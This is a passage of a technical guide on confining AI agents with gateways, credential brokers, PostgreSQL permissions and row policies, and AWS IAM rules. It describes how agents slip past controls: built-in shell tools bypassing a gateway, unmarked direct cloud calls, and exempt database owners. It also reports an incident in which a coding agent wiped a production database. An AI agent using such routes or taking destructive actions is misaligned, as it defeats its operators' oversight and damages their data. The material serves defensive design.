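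The wholesaler can fix this by stopping the replenishment service from using its own authority to carry out the agent's requests. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a broker that issues a new token each time one agent delegates to another. Each token grants less access than the last, expires soon and works only for the agent that receives it, so a thief can't use it elsewhere. At the wholesaler, the agent would pass the service a token for branch 7, and the service would use that token to place the order. The wholesaler would have to change the service, because the database can identify only the service's account.

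### Three ways to make a gateway unavoidable

Some rules need a component between the agent and the resource. The bucket's access policy can confine the agent to branch 7's folder, but it can't detect that a report in that folder lists branch 3's supplier prices. A gateway can read the report before forwarding it.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) places such a gateway in front of all the tool servers that agents use on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. For each call, the gateway sends the agent, the user, the tool and its arguments to a policy engine. The sample policy allows reads in the agent's own part of the cluster, requires a person to approve disruptive production changes, and always blocks scaling a service down to zero. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a similar gateway as the single chokepoint for actions, but keeps the authorisation in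 the systems behind it.

Whether a gateway is the only route to a resource depends on the deployment. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway on a host for which the agent has no credentials. The gateway verifies a signature on each user message, ties the session to that user, and checks every tool call against the user's role and against rules on arguments such as file paths and recipients. Kodathala tested it with two agent runtimes whose built-in shell, file and web tools were still switched on, and the model performed the sensitive action with those tools without ever calling the gateway.

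The weakest of Kodathala's three proposed remedies is a configuration check, a command-line program that scans the settings files of common runtimes and fails if they register the gateway alongside overlapping built-in tools. It is light enough to run on every change, and it catches an omission that would otherwise go unnoticed. It could flag the shell on the wholesaler's agent, but it would miss the access key in the retired export script because it reads only settings.

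A locked network blocks more by running the agent on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway, with none of the host's files mounted. A tool that evades the gateway then can't reach outside systems or the host's files. This would block direct connections from the agent to the wholesaler's database, storage API and controller. It wouldn't block the contractor's app, which connects from elsewhere, or the agent's calls to services the gateway allows, such as the package registry in the OpenAI incident.

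Kodathala ranks a credential broker as the strongest remedy. Secrets exist only on the gateway, the agent refers to them by placeholder names, and the gateway fills in the real values after authorising a call. A tool that bypasses the gateway then has no credential to present. This works only if there is no other copy, so the wholesaler remains exposed through the old migration password until somebody finds and revokes it. The ranking also assumes that the resource requires a credential. If the cold-room controller accepts commands from anyone on its network, a broker doesn't protect it, and the wholesaler has to rely on the locked network.

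By default, aiAuthZ only returns a verdict and the runtime carries out the call, so the runtime needs its own working credentials. The broker is used in an optional mode where the gateway forwards permitted calls itself.

In Kodathala's main test, 15 models faced eight attack scenarios. The models that completed all eight refused between 38% and 100% of them, and with the gateway no attack succeeded on any model. Kodathala acknowledges that the gateway result follows almost directly from the set-up, because the policy denied the caller the tools the attacks needed. A comparison on nine case studies of agent failures is more informative. The full design blocked all nine, while rules on arguments alone blocked four because they couldn't distinguish an impostor from the owner.

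On banking tasks from AgentDojo, the gateway blocked all seven calls that would have served the attacker, but it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and task completion without an attack fell from 100% to 80%. The signature did not help on these tasks because the calls prompted by the injected text carried the user's own authority, and only the list of known payees stopped them. No measurement compares the three remedies with one another, so their ranking is based on Kodathala's reasoning.

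Separate evidence suggests that brokers can keep keys away from agents. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) presents a self-reported test of Corvic Security Vault in which the agent's code named a connector and completed an authenticated call without holding a reusable credential. Unrelated destinations received no credential. In *Caging the Agents*, a proxy in a separate container beside each agent has a similar effect. An attacker who takes over the agent can't steal the keys but can still send requests through the proxy, so the proxy needs limits on destinations, request rates and request sizes.

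### Resources that reject every other credential

A designer who only adds a broker still has to search for forgotten keys that bypass it. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, avoid much of that search by configuring the resource to reject any production change that doesn't come from the broker. The wholesaler's migration password would then no longer allow anyone to write orders, even if the designer never found it.

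In their design, the agent holds no credential for changing anything in production. It proposes a specific change, such as opening one network port to one range of addresses, and a separate admission service examines the proposal and signs a certificate for it. The broker carries out the change only if all of these conditions hold:

- The signature is valid, the certificate is within its time window and nobody has used it before.
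- The request matches the operation, target and parameters in the certificate.
- The policy version is current and no revocation has happened since the certificate was issued.
- The live system hasn't drifted too far from the state that the admission service examined.
- The platform, or a proxy that every such request must pass, can enforce each limit in the certificate.

The broker then obtains a temporary credential limited to that change, uses it and records the outcome.

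On AWS, organisation-wide policies deny high-risk changes unless the caller is the broker or a session with the broker's tags. These tags are separate from the markers that AWS adds to some agent traffic. On Kubernetes, the agents' accounts lack permission to create, update or delete protected objects, and a further check rejects changes without the broker's annotations. Where the platform can't express a limit, such as a particular port number, the broker's proxy inspects the request. The design governs only changes, so it wouldn't stop the wholesaler's agent from reading another branch's prices.

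In He and Yu's tests, the broker rejected all 1,000 cases in each of nine fault scenarios, including uncertified, altered and replayed requests. None of the scenarios included a direct call to AWS or Kubernetes with another credential, and their security proof assumes that the platform rejects such calls. The results are good evidence that the broker checks its input correctly, but whoever deploys it has to test that the resource rejects calls that bypass the broker.

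The broker added a median of 28.2 milliseconds to a Kubernetes change and 136.9 to an AWS one, although the paper's conclusion gives about 195 for AWS. These delays are tolerable for firewall rules or stock orders. Revocation took up to 5.2 seconds to reach the broker. Temporary AWS credentials last at least 15 minutes, so a stolen one can be used within its limits until it expires. If the broker fails, agents can't make any changes. People keep emergency accounts outside the broker for such cases, and those accounts also belong in the inventory.

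### Routes outside the gate

In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) also puts a gate at the last point before an effect and lists what could bypass it for each kind of effect. The gate (CXI for short) checks where the authority for an action came from. It admits the action only if the sensitive fields, the effect as the receiving system will interpret it, and the decision to act at all each have authority for that same action. For example, a file path from an error log may fill in the path field once trusted code has validated it, but the log can't choose the tool or mark an approval as given.

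| Kind of effect | Bypass check |
|---|---|
| Files | Deny or wrap direct file interfaces and helper paths |
| Commands | Never run raw command text from untrusted content |
| Network services | Hold other clients to the same policy and permission |
| Code repositories | Stop a patch from running unprocessed or being reused on another version |
| Agent memory | Refuse entries that are stale or lack a recorded origin |
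| Other agents and bots | Treat copied text as untrusted again when they read it |
| Packages and build systems | Require separate authority for install scripts and workflow side effects |

An inventory that starts from network diagrams can easily miss several of these routes. An install script can run with administrator rights when a host updates a package, and a harness may retry a failed order through code that skips the first check. Santos-Grueiro's deployment checklist includes retries, batching, generated files, alternate clients and helper APIs.

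Santos-Grueiro treats the bypass checks as part of the security claim rather than as optional hardening. If a deployment leaves a route with side effects outside the gate, the guarantee doesn't hold for that route, because the gate "cannot protect a sink call that bypasses it" (a sink is the endpoint where the effect happens). The guarantee still formally holds for the other routes, but one open route can undermine them in practice, for instance if it gives access to the gate's own policy file.

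CXI had no observed escapes (unauthorised actions that got through its gate) in 720 AgentDojo episodes or in 400 episodes of work on code repositories. These results don't cover routes that nobody had connected to the gate. CXI completed the task safely in 231 of the repository episodes. Of the rest, 73 failed because the system couldn't parse the model's output, 61 had no authorisation for the effect, and 35 ran with authorisation but didn't complete the task.

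An audit of the policies used in the evaluation covered 24 endpoints and 149 fields. Its first pass produced 18 findings, nine of them high-severity, such as unclassified effects and permissions with no stated destination. Santos-Grueiro resolved the blocking problems before the final evaluation. The system's own designer had prepared these policies for a known set of tasks, so a first inventory of a working business will probably have more gaps.

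## Enforcing rules in the database

A rule in the database server applies on all five routes to the wholesaler's orders, except to accounts that are exempt from it. The mechanisms below are from PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database. Most large databases have equivalents, though the exemptions differ between products.

The orders table has 120,000 rows, of which 10,000 belong to branch 7. The wholesaler wants the agent to see and place orders for that branch only, and to spend at most 5,000 euros per order and 6,000 euros per day. PostgreSQL can enforce all of this, but the daily limit takes far more care than the rest.

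### A separate role and its grants

A role in PostgreSQL is an account that can log in, hold permissions and own tables. The agent needs its own role, because the server can't distinguish callers that share one.

By default, a new role can't read or change any existing table until somebody grants it permission. Each grant covers one kind of operation, such as reading, inserting, updating or deleting, on a whole table or on named columns. The wholesaler lets the agent read the stock table and every column of the orders table except the supplier's discount, but doesn't let it delete anything. When the agent adds an order, it may fill in the branch, product, quantity and amount. The server adds the date from its own clock, because an agent that could choose the date could record one day's spending as if it were spread over a week.

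The role that creates a table owns it, and the owner can change its structure or drop it. No grant on a table includes the power to drop it, so an agent connected through an ordinary role that owns nothing can't drop a table, whatever text it has read.

A developer who lacked this separation lost a live database in July 2026. The developer's Reddit post, quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), says that Claude Code wiped the database within ten minutes of a first try. According to a Russian news report based on the same post, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), the developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the production database and let it run commands and repair the schema (the definition of the tables) unsupervised. The agent used a tool that compares schema versions using a scratch database, which the tool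 wipes before it starts, and gave it the production database's address as the scratch one. The reset wiped all 22 tables, including users and reviews, and two of them disappeared completely because the project's outdated schema files didn't include them. The database belonged to a personal project, and the developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) blames the tools more than the agents. Madden leads the engineering of Prisma, the tool in this case. Prisma used to wipe its scratch database without asking, and its documentation could only warn users not to enter the production database's address for it. The new version plans schema changes without connecting to any database and has no command that wipes one. That should prevent this accident, but Madden concedes that no tool can stop a process with production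 credentials from opening its own connection.

The server would have blocked a role that didn't own the tables from dropping them. But the developer had asked the agent to repair the schema, which requires ownership. In such cases, the agent can own a copy of the database and prepare the change there. Then a person or a separate service can apply it to the live database. Prisma has announced such a service, which takes a backup before applying the change.

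### Row-level security

Grants can't separate branch 7's orders from other branches' orders in the same table. To do that, the table's owner turns on row-level security and attaches a policy, which is a condition on each row. Crunchy Data's *Row Security Policies*, a hosted copy of the PostgreSQL manual, explains that the server doesn't process rows for which the condition isn't true. A separate condition can govern new and changed rows. If the owner turns on row-level security but writes no policy, ordinary roles see no rows.

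The wholesaler's policy requires a row's branch to match the branch assigned to the role. When the agent counts all orders, it gets 10,000 and no error. If it tries to change every order, only branch 7's orders change, and if it tries to insert an order for branch 3, it gets an error. An agent that doesn't know its reads are silently filtered may report the branch's total when asked for the company's, so its instructions should specify which rows it can see.

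The policy also needs a trustworthy way to determine the branch. Web applications often log in with one shared account and store the customer's identity in a session setting, which the policy reads. This works when the application's code writes every query, but an agent that writes its own queries can change the setting. A safer policy looks up the login role's branch in a table that the agent can't change. Policies run with the caller's privileges, so the agent's role needs permission to read that table.

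The PostgreSQL documentation lists the exempt roles:

- Superusers and roles with the BYPASSRLS attribute always skip row-level security.
- Table owners normally skip it, unless the owner forces row-level security on the table.

Only a table's owner can turn row-level security on or off and add policies. Forcing it on the owner protects against accidents, but the owner can undo this. Bytebase's *Common Postgres Row-Level-Security footguns* lists not forcing it as a common mistake.

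The exemption for owners makes the wholesaler's old migration account especially dangerous. An account that ran migrations probably created the tables and still owns them, so neither the branch policy nor a missing grant would restrict it. A view (a stored query that users read like a table) applies its owner's row policies by default, so one created by an exempt role can show the agent all 120,000 orders. The command that empties a whole table also ignores row policies, so the agent's role shouldn't have permission to run it. Even a correct policy can leak a little information, such as when an error about a duplicate value reveals that a hidden row exists.

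### Limits on a single order

A check constraint is a condition on the values in one row. If a constraint limits the amount to 5,000 euros, the server refuses an order for 5,200 from anyone, including superusers and the table's owner, although the owner can remove the constraint.

That strictness is a problem if the buyers sometimes need to place larger orders. The wholesaler can instead put the limit in the agent's row policy, where it applies only to the agent's role. Or it can keep the constraint but restrict it to orders the agent placed, provided the server fills in who placed each one.

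The constraint checks the amount that the agent entered in the row. If the agent enters 400 euros for goods that cost 5,200, the row satisfies the constraint. The limit is meaningful only if the server calculates the amount from the quantity and the price list.

### Two orders at the same moment

An agent limited to 5,000 euros per order can still place ten orders, so the wholesaler also wants a daily limit. PostgreSQL's check constraints look at one row at a time, so they can't add up a day's orders. The usual next step is a trigger, a procedure that the server runs whenever somebody inserts or changes a row. The trigger adds the new order to branch 7's other orders for the day and raises an error if the total exceeds 6,000 euros.

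This works when orders arrive one after another but can fail when two arrive together, perhaps because the harness sent an order again after a timeout. Under PostgreSQL's default settings, a transaction (a group of changes that take effect together or not at all) can't read another transaction's uncommitted changes.

| Step | First order | Second order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trigger finds 0 euros spent today | – |
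| 2 | – | Trigger finds 0 euros spent today |
| 3 | 4,000 is under 6,000, so the insert goes ahead | – |
| 4 | – | 4,000 is under 6,000, so the insert goes ahead |
| 5 | Commits | Commits |

Branch 7 has now spent 8,000 euros, although each check was correct for the data it read. The PostgreSQL Wiki calls this write skew. Two transactions each read data that the other is changing and use it to decide what to write, and the result could not have occurred if they had run one after the other.

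PostgreSQL's strictest isolation level, Serializable, prevents it. Isolation levels determine how far simultaneous transactions can affect one another, and the PostgreSQL manual lists this kind of anomaly as possible at every other level. Under Serializable, both transactions run until one commits, and then the other fails. The client has to retry the failed transaction. The manual says the retry must include all the logic that chose the statements and values, which is why the server doesn't retry automatically. With an agent, that logic may include the model's decision to place the order. On the second attempt, the trigger finds 4,000 euros already spent and rejects the order.

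An administrator can make Serializable the default isolation level, but an agent, like any other client, can choose a lower level for its own session. Serializable's protection holds only among transactions that all use it, so the trigger should check the level and refuse any order submitted at a lower one.

Locking is another remedy. Before adding up the orders, the trigger locks a row that represents branch 7, and the second order waits until the first has committed. Because the trigger takes the lock, every writer has to wait, including a script that inserts orders directly. Such a script would bypass a lock taken only by the ordering tool. Locking the whole orders table would also work, but it would delay orders from all 12 branches.

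For the wholesaler, the best choice is probably a small table of daily totals with one row for each branch and day. The trigger adds each order to the right total, and an ordinary check constraint keeps the total at or below 6,000. Two simultaneous orders must then update the same row, so the second waits for the first and fails because it would raise the total from 4,000 to 8,000. The rule now applies to one row instead of many, and it holds at whatever isolation level the agent's session has chosen. The trigger must also adjust the total when somebody edits or cancels an order, and the agent must not have permission to change the totals directly.

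### Restricted procedures

The wholesaler can go further by replacing the agent's permission to insert orders with permission to run one stored procedure, which accepts a product and a quantity. The procedure looks up the price, calculates the amount and inserts the order. The agent can no longer state a false price because the procedure does not take a price as input. The procedure is close to the narrow query facility that Anderson thought a trustworthy builder could secure.

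The procedure has to run with its owner's privileges because the agent no longer has any of its own on the orders. This makes the procedure a potential confused deputy, a program that can be tricked into misusing its authority. If it accepted the branch as an argument, the agent could order for branch 3, and the row policy might not stop it because the procedure's owner may be exempt. The procedure should instead determine the branch from the role that logged in. It can't rely on the current user, because PostgreSQL reports the owner as the current user while the procedure runs.

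Procedures also limit what the agent can do for the business, because somebody has to write and review a new one for each new kind of request. The wholesaler could reasonably use procedures for placing orders and let the agent write its own queries to check stock.

| Rule | Mechanism | Who can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| No access to supplier discounts | Column grants | Superusers and the table owner |
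| Branch 7 only | Row-level security | Superusers, BYPASSRLS roles and, unless forced, the table owner |
| 5,000 euros per order | Check constraint | Nobody, until the owner removes it |
| 6,000 euros per day | Trigger and table of totals | Whoever can switch off the trigger or edit the totals |
| Prices from the price list | Restricted procedure | Any role that can still insert orders directly |

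### What models write when the database has no constraint

It would be simpler to tell the agent about the daily limit and let it write SQL that respects it. Kalumin and Deshpande (2026), in *When the Application Layer Is Disposable*, tested that approach on a university database with six rules that its schema didn't enforce. Four required identifiers, names or email addresses to be unique across several tables, one limited each instructor to five advisees, and one required everyone with the same role to have the same access profile.

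For each of the six rules, they described one specific insert or update and asked Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra to write the SQL. Each model did this five times with a prompt that didn't mention the rules and five times with one that stated all six, giving 60 outputs in each condition.

When the prompt omitted the rules, none of the 60 outputs contained a check. No model could have guessed the limit of five advisees, but unique identifiers are a common convention, and the models didn't check for those either.

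With the rules stated, the outputs varied widely:

- In 40, a condition restricted the write silently. If the rule would be broken, the statement changes no rows and reports no error.
- In 15, the code checked the rule and raised an error if the write would break it.
- In 4, there was no guard at all.
- One output was empty.

A silent restriction protects the data when nothing else is running, but an agent that doesn't check how many rows changed may report that it placed an order when it didn't. Most of these outputs, including those that raise an error, are unsafe under simultaneous writes because they check first and write afterwards, as the naive trigger does. Only one of the 60 used Serializable isolation with retries. Some took locks that work only if every other writer takes the same ones, and one locked seven of the eight tables to insert a single row.

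The researchers classified the code by reading it and didn't run it against a busy database, so the study doesn't show how often the rules would be broken in practice. Two models and six rules are also a small sample. The variety is still a good reason to avoid this approach, since someone would have to review each new output for mistakes that even experienced programmers make.

### Making rules across tables cheaper

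Databases usually leave such rules to applications because checking them on every write uses a lot of computing resources. Kalumin and Deshpande propose constraint indexes, small in-memory structures that hold only the values needed to check a rule.

Suppose an identifier must be unique across separate tables for students and instructors. The index keeps one combined list of identifiers. A transaction that adds a student locks the new identifier, checks that it isn't already in the list, reserves it, and only then writes the student's row. A simultaneous transaction adding an instructor with the same identifier must wait for the same lock, even though it writes to a different table. If a transaction fails, the system undoes its reservation. After a restart, the system rebuilds the list from the tables.

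They built this as a PostgreSQL extension and compared it with auxiliary tables like the wholesaler's daily totals, which are also correct but slower. With 256 clients writing at once, constraint indexes processed up to 2.41 times as many transactions as the better of two auxiliary-table designs. The largest gain came when a person could contribute to at most 20 items and an item could have at most ten contributors. The extension then handled 88,100 transactions a second, compared with 36,600 for the better auxiliary-table design and 91,900 with no enforcement. In the other workloads where constraint indexes enforced every rule, they processed 1.09 to 1.54 times as many transactions.

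Triggers that query the tables directly were sometimes faster than the auxiliary tables, but they ran at PostgreSQL's default isolation level and could allow violations. The researchers didn't measure how making them correct would affect their speed.

The prototype can't yet serve as a guardrail against an agent. It relies on every writer calling its functions and doesn't stop a plain insert that skips them, so it fails the reference monitor's requirement that the check always runs. The wholesaler also doesn't need the speed, since a branch that places a few orders a day won't notice the delay from updating a total.

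Another suggestion from the same paper could help sooner. A new rule could only raise alerts at first, then start blocking writes once the alerts show that it doesn't catch legitimate work. The wholesaler could run its 6,000-euro limit this way for a month before enforcing it.

### Permissions given to the model as text

Table and column permissions are simpler than limits across rows, so a model might follow them more reliably. Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, using two public collections of database questions, Spider and BIRD. They moved the databases to PostgreSQL and defined four roles for each, ranging from access to everything to access to only a few harmless tables. Given a question, the schema and the role's permissions, the model had to write the query if the permissions allowed it and refuse otherwise.

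When GPT-4o-mini made the decision in one step, without worked examples, it let through 29% of the Spider requests it should have refused. A second model that compared the finished SQL with the permissions reduced this to 14%. On BIRD, which has longer policies, the two-step method let through about 5%, but more than a fifth of its refusals were wrong.

The study's main score combines these two kinds of mistake into one number between 0 and 1. On BIRD, the two-step method's score fell from 0.90 with short policies to 0.69 with long ones. Training the small model Mistral-7B on examples of permitted and forbidden requests from the Spider collection raised its score to 0.933 on Spider, but it scored only 0.663 on BIRD.

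These models were small or inexpensive even in 2025, and current ones would very likely do better, but the comparison with the database doesn't depend on the models' age. The researchers produced the correct answers with a deterministic program that compares the tables and columns a question needs with the role's permissions. PostgreSQL makes essentially the same comparison using its grants when a query runs, and its accuracy doesn't fall as the list of permissions grows. Giving the agent its permissions as text still helps it explain refusals and waste fewer queries, but that text shouldn't be the only thing preventing an office clerk from reading the salary column.

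### Records that are no longer valid

Some rules depend on a record's state. A wholesaler might keep last year's purchasing policy for auditors and mark it as revoked. If the agent's search returns it along with the current one, the agent may follow the revoked policy.

In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) studied this problem in five systems that store an agent's memory. They loaded each system with a revoked policy that allowed a harmful action and a current one that prohibited it. They then asked an ordinary question and recorded what the agent decided. The main comparison covers two configurations that returned both records. In each configuration, they tested every defence on nine scenarios with nine models, running each combination ten times, for a total of 1,620 trials per defence.

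| Defence | What it does | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent receives both records | 43.1% |
| Prompt hardening | Tells the agent to disregard superseded facts | 37.2% |
| Output filter | Blocks a chosen action that conflicts with current policy | 18.1% |
| Store-level filter | Leaves revoked records out of the search | 0% |

Prompt hardening helped little because the agent received only the wording of the retrieved policies, not the store's record of which policy had been superseded. The output filter did better, but the researchers gave it the text of the revoked policies, which it wouldn't have in a real deployment. More capable models weren't reliably safer. Without a defence, the rate of unsafe actions ranged from 15.0% for Grok-4-Fast to 60.0% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, both from the group of cheaper models.

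The perfect result for the store-level filter depends on accurate labels. In these trials, the researchers wrote the revocation marks themselves and confirmed they were in place. When the systems had to infer from ordinary text that one policy replaced another, three of them never recorded the revocation. A fourth, Zep, recorded it in some scenarios but didn't expose the mark to applications, so no application could filter on it. One of the two configurations in the table, of a system called mem0, was also tested with its standard filter off. In normal use, mem0 leaves out records that carry the mark.

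In PostgreSQL, the wholesaler can get the same effect with a row-level security policy that hides expired rows from the agent's role but leaves them visible to the auditors, although someone still has to enter the expiry date.

### Rules about how rows combine

Row-level security controls which rows a query can use, but it can't base that on the query's result. Suppose the agent should learn the average price that the wholesaler's branches pay for flour, but not what any other branch pays. The server can't calculate the average if the policy hides the other branches' rows, and the agent can read each price if the policy shows them. A view or procedure could supply the average, but someone would have to anticipate each such question.

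Data flow control addresses this with rules about which input rows may contribute to an output row, and in what combination. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) describes an early version called FlowGuard. One of its policies protects people in published statistics. When a user with the role "Public" queries the table of constituents, FlowGuard counts the different people whose data contributed to each result row and drops any row with fewer than three. A similar rule for the wholesaler would release an average only if at least three branches contributed to it.

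"Contributed" is hard to define in a way that doesn't depend on how the database runs the query. Database theory records the origin of a result as an expression in which × joins two rows and + combines alternatives. A result might have the origin *a*₁×*b*₁ + *a*₁×*b*₂. The database may save time by adding up the *b* rows before the join, which gives *a*₁×(*b*₁ + *b*₂). The two expressions are equivalent, but counting the row symbols would give four for the first and three for the second. FlowGuard therefore applies its rules to the fully multiplied-out form, which is the same for both.

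Recording these expressions for every result would be too slow. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) reports that it can slow queries by a factor of 10,000 or more. FlowGuard rewrites the query instead. If the query already groups rows to calculate an average, the rewritten version also counts the distinct contributors in each group and removes groups with too few. On a selection of queries from TPC-H, a standard database benchmark, this added almost no time to most and made some faster. The alternatives that record origins had at least ten times as much overhead.

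Summers and Wu (2026), in *Data Flow Control*, tested a successor, Passant, more widely. They ran it on five database systems, including PostgreSQL, and found an average overhead of about zero. In a detailed test on one of the systems, the overhead stayed below 10% for every query except one, which included a check for matching rows that Passant has to convert into a full join.

Another test compared Passant with GPT-5.2, a language model. A table held 1,000 items that could move between states only in a permitted order, and 30% of 1,000 attempted updates broke this rule. Both systems stopped every invalid update and allowed every valid one, but Passant was about a hundred times faster. So a capable model can apply a short, clear rule reliably, at least when nobody is trying to mislead it. The reasons to enforce such a rule in the database are speed and a guarantee that doesn't depend on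 how the input is worded.

Passant's policies can also call a language model, for instance to decide whether a messy receipt category means a meal. *Environment Steering* (2026) notes that only this judgement is then subject to the model's uncertainty, while the rest of the check remains deterministic.

Both systems rewrite each query before the database engine receives it, so they work with unmodified databases but, like a gateway, protect only the queries sent through them.

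The rules also apply to each query separately. An agent could ask for the average flour price across four branches and then across three of them. Both results satisfy the minimum of three, but the agent could use them to calculate the price at the fourth branch. Blocking this would require a record of earlier queries, much as the daily spending limit requires a running total. Summers and colleagues list enforcement across a sequence of queries as an open research problem.

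## Enforcing rules in cloud identity and access management

The wholesaler's database server can check a branch number or a daily total because those values are in its tables. The reports bucket is a cloud service, and the cloud provider's identity and access management (IAM) system controls who may do what with it. IAM doesn't check what a report contains, but it covers all four routes to the bucket because the storage service applies it to every request.

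### How AWS decides a request

If the bucket is on Amazon Web Services (AWS), a policy can refer to four things about a request: the principal that signed it, the action (such as reading a file), the resource, and the context. The context is a set of named values, such as the time, the network the request came from, or the tags on the caller's session.

Each policy contains statements that allow or deny certain actions, sometimes depending on the context of the request. According to AWS (2025), the service first searches every applicable policy for a statement that denies the request. If it finds one, it refuses the request, whatever the other policies allow. By default, it also refuses any request that no policy allows. The exception is the account's root user, which has full access from the start, like a database superuser, so no agent should have its credentials.

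AWS lists nine types of policy, and six of them matter most here. An agent usually works through a role, an identity that a caller takes on for a limited time. The caller receives temporary credentials, and a session lasts as long as those credentials are valid.

| Policy | Attached to | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Identity policy | A role or user | Grants actions |
| Resource policy | A resource, such as a bucket | Grants actions to the principals it names |
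| Permissions boundary | A role or user | Caps what the identity policy can grant |
| Session policy | One session | Caps that session |
| Service control policy | Accounts in an organisation | Caps every principal in those accounts |
| Resource control policy | Accounts in an organisation | Caps access to their resources, even by outside callers |

Any of the six policy types can also contain an explicit denial. The four that cap permissions never grant them, so a role with a broad permissions boundary and no identity policy can do nothing by itself. Service control policies bind even the root user of a member account, but they don't apply to the organisation's management account, so that account is a bad place to run an agent.

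A boundary is particularly useful if the agent's work includes changing IAM policies, because an agent that edits its own role's policy still can't exceed the boundary, provided it isn't permitted to change or remove the boundary.

### Four actions under three policies

Suppose the agent's role allows it to read, list, write and delete reports. The security team has attached a boundary that allows reading, listing and writing. Tonight's task is to summarize last month's reports, and somebody has reused the session policy from a clean-up job, which allows reading, listing and deleting.

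| Action | Role | Boundary | Session policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allowed |
| Write | Allows | Allows | Silent | Refused |
| Delete | Allows | Silent | Allows | Refused |
| List | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allowed |

Only reading and listing are allowed, because an action has to appear in all three policies. The boundary made the carelessly written session policy harmless. But none of the policies explicitly denies anything. Writing and deleting fail only because one policy doesn't include them, which AWS calls an implicit denial. A policy on the bucket can override some implicit denials.

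### When the bucket's own policy grants access

Within one account, a resource policy normally adds to the permissions granted by the role's own policy. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* describes the result as the union of the two, so permission from either policy is enough. The permissions boundary and session policy may still limit what the bucket's policy grants, depending on how that policy identifies the agent.

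If the bucket's policy grants deletion to the agent's role, the agent still can't delete reports, because the role's permissions boundary doesn't allow deletion. If the policy instead grants deletion to one named session of that role, the agent can delete reports in that session. AWS treats the session as the principal making the request and states that implicit denials in the identity policy, permissions boundary or session policy don't limit a grant made directly to the session.

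The rule for a single account can be written with sets of actions. Let *I* be what the identity policy allows, *B* the boundary and *S* the session policy. Let *R* be what the bucket's policy grants to the role and *T* what it grants to the session. Let *O* be what the organisation-wide policies permit and *X* everything that any policy explicitly denies. Then:

allowed = (*O* ∩ (((*I* ∪ *R*) ∩ *B* ∩ *S*) ∪ *T*)) − *X*

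Putting deletion in *R* changes nothing in the example, whereas putting it in *T* adds it to reading and listing.

A third way to write the grant is to name everyone as the principal and add a condition that the caller's role must be the agent's. Boundaries and session policies don't limit this grant, even though it looks equivalent to naming the role. The wholesaler should therefore write an explicit denial for anything the agent must never do, since an explicit denial overrides every grant. The wholesaler should also keep the agent from editing the bucket's policy, or the agent could remove a denial there or write itself a grant.

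The bucket is a good place for such a denial. A bucket rule that denies deletion to everyone except one maintenance role also blocks deletions made with the forgotten key in the export script, whichever user the key belongs to.

### Marks on requests from agents

This works well when the agent has its own role. But a coding assistant on a developer's machine often runs with the developer's credentials, in which case a policy that stops the role from deleting files also stops the developer. A permissions boundary on a shared role has the same drawback.

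AWS deals with part of this problem by marking requests that come through its managed MCP servers, one of which gives agents access to more than 15,000 AWS operations. According to AWS, the server authenticates the signed request, adds two context keys and forwards the request to the target service, which allows or denies it under the customer's existing policies. One key, aws:ViaAWSMCPService, is true for any request that came through a managed MCP server. The other, aws:CalledViaAWSMCP, gives the name of the server. The wholesaler can deny deletion whenever the first key is true and still let its developers delete files themselves.

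A caller can't forge these marks because AWS adds them inside its own service, after the caller has sent the request. Other context values are less trustworthy. For example, AWS warns against using the client program's name to block unauthorised callers, because the caller supplies that name and can enter anything.

The conditions need careful wording. AWS's documentation is inconsistent about whether a direct call has the first key set to false or lacks it altogether, but a rule that denies deletion when the key is true works either way. Negative conditions are riskier because a "not equal" test in AWS's policy language also succeeds when the key is missing. One AWS example denies operations on Kubernetes clusters when the second key is not equal to the name of the Kubernetes MCP server, so it would also block developers' direct commands, which lack that key. The version in AWS's guidance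 on agent access avoids this by also requiring that the request came through a managed MCP server.

During the preview of its MCP server, AWS had separate permissions for using the server, and some customers may have denied those permissions to keep agents out. AWS says these denials no longer have any effect and that customers must rewrite them with the new keys.

Requests from a company's own MCP server aren't marked automatically. The server has to attach session tags, which are labels such as "AI", when it assumes a role, and policies can then check for them. But an agent that can edit the server's code, or use the credentials the server uses to assume the role, can make requests without the tag.

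### Requests without a mark

AWS itself describes a larger gap in the marks that the managed MCP servers add to requests. A coding assistant with a shell can use the credentials on the machine to call the storage service directly. That request doesn't pass through an MCP server, so it has no mark, and a rule that denies deletion to marked requests doesn't apply. The role's permissions, its boundary and the organisation-wide policies still apply, so if the role can't delete files, the agent can't delete them by any route.

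AWS recommends taking general-purpose tools away from agents that should work only through MCP. That can close the gap, but as an agent-side guardrail it has the weaknesses already described. The mark is most useful when an agent shares a person's broad credentials, which is also when an unmarked call can do the most damage. It is a reasonable protection against mistakes by an agent that uses the intended tool, but a poor substitute for a separate role.

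An agent given a separate role may still be able to use others. In June 2026, AWS (2026) announced that an agent using its MCP server could specify a different account or role for each command. Previously, the developer had to stop the session and change the credentials. The change saves time, but choosing a narrow role in the settings file no longer confines the agent if the machine has other profiles it can use. The inventory of routes should include all of those profiles.

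Marks can also disappear when one cloud service calls another. AWS's *Forward access sessions* (2025) describes a safer arrangement, in which the first service passes on the caller's identity and permissions. For example, when a role downloads an encrypted file, the storage service calls the key service to decrypt it, and the key service checks that the same role may use the key. This avoids the confused deputy problem, in which a service uses its own permissions to do something the caller isn't allowed to do.

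Some services make requests under their own role instead of using the caller's credentials. AWS's documentation states that aws:CalledVia, its general key for tracing chains of service calls, is then absent. It describes the MCP marks as present when the MCP service uses the caller's credentials, which implies that they don't carry over to a request that another service makes under its own role. CloudFormation, which builds cloud resources from a template, is one exception for the general keys. According to AWS's *Forward access sessions (FAS) requests and permission evaluation*, it keeps the general mark for calls through a service even when the user gives it a separate role, although a few resource types behave differently.

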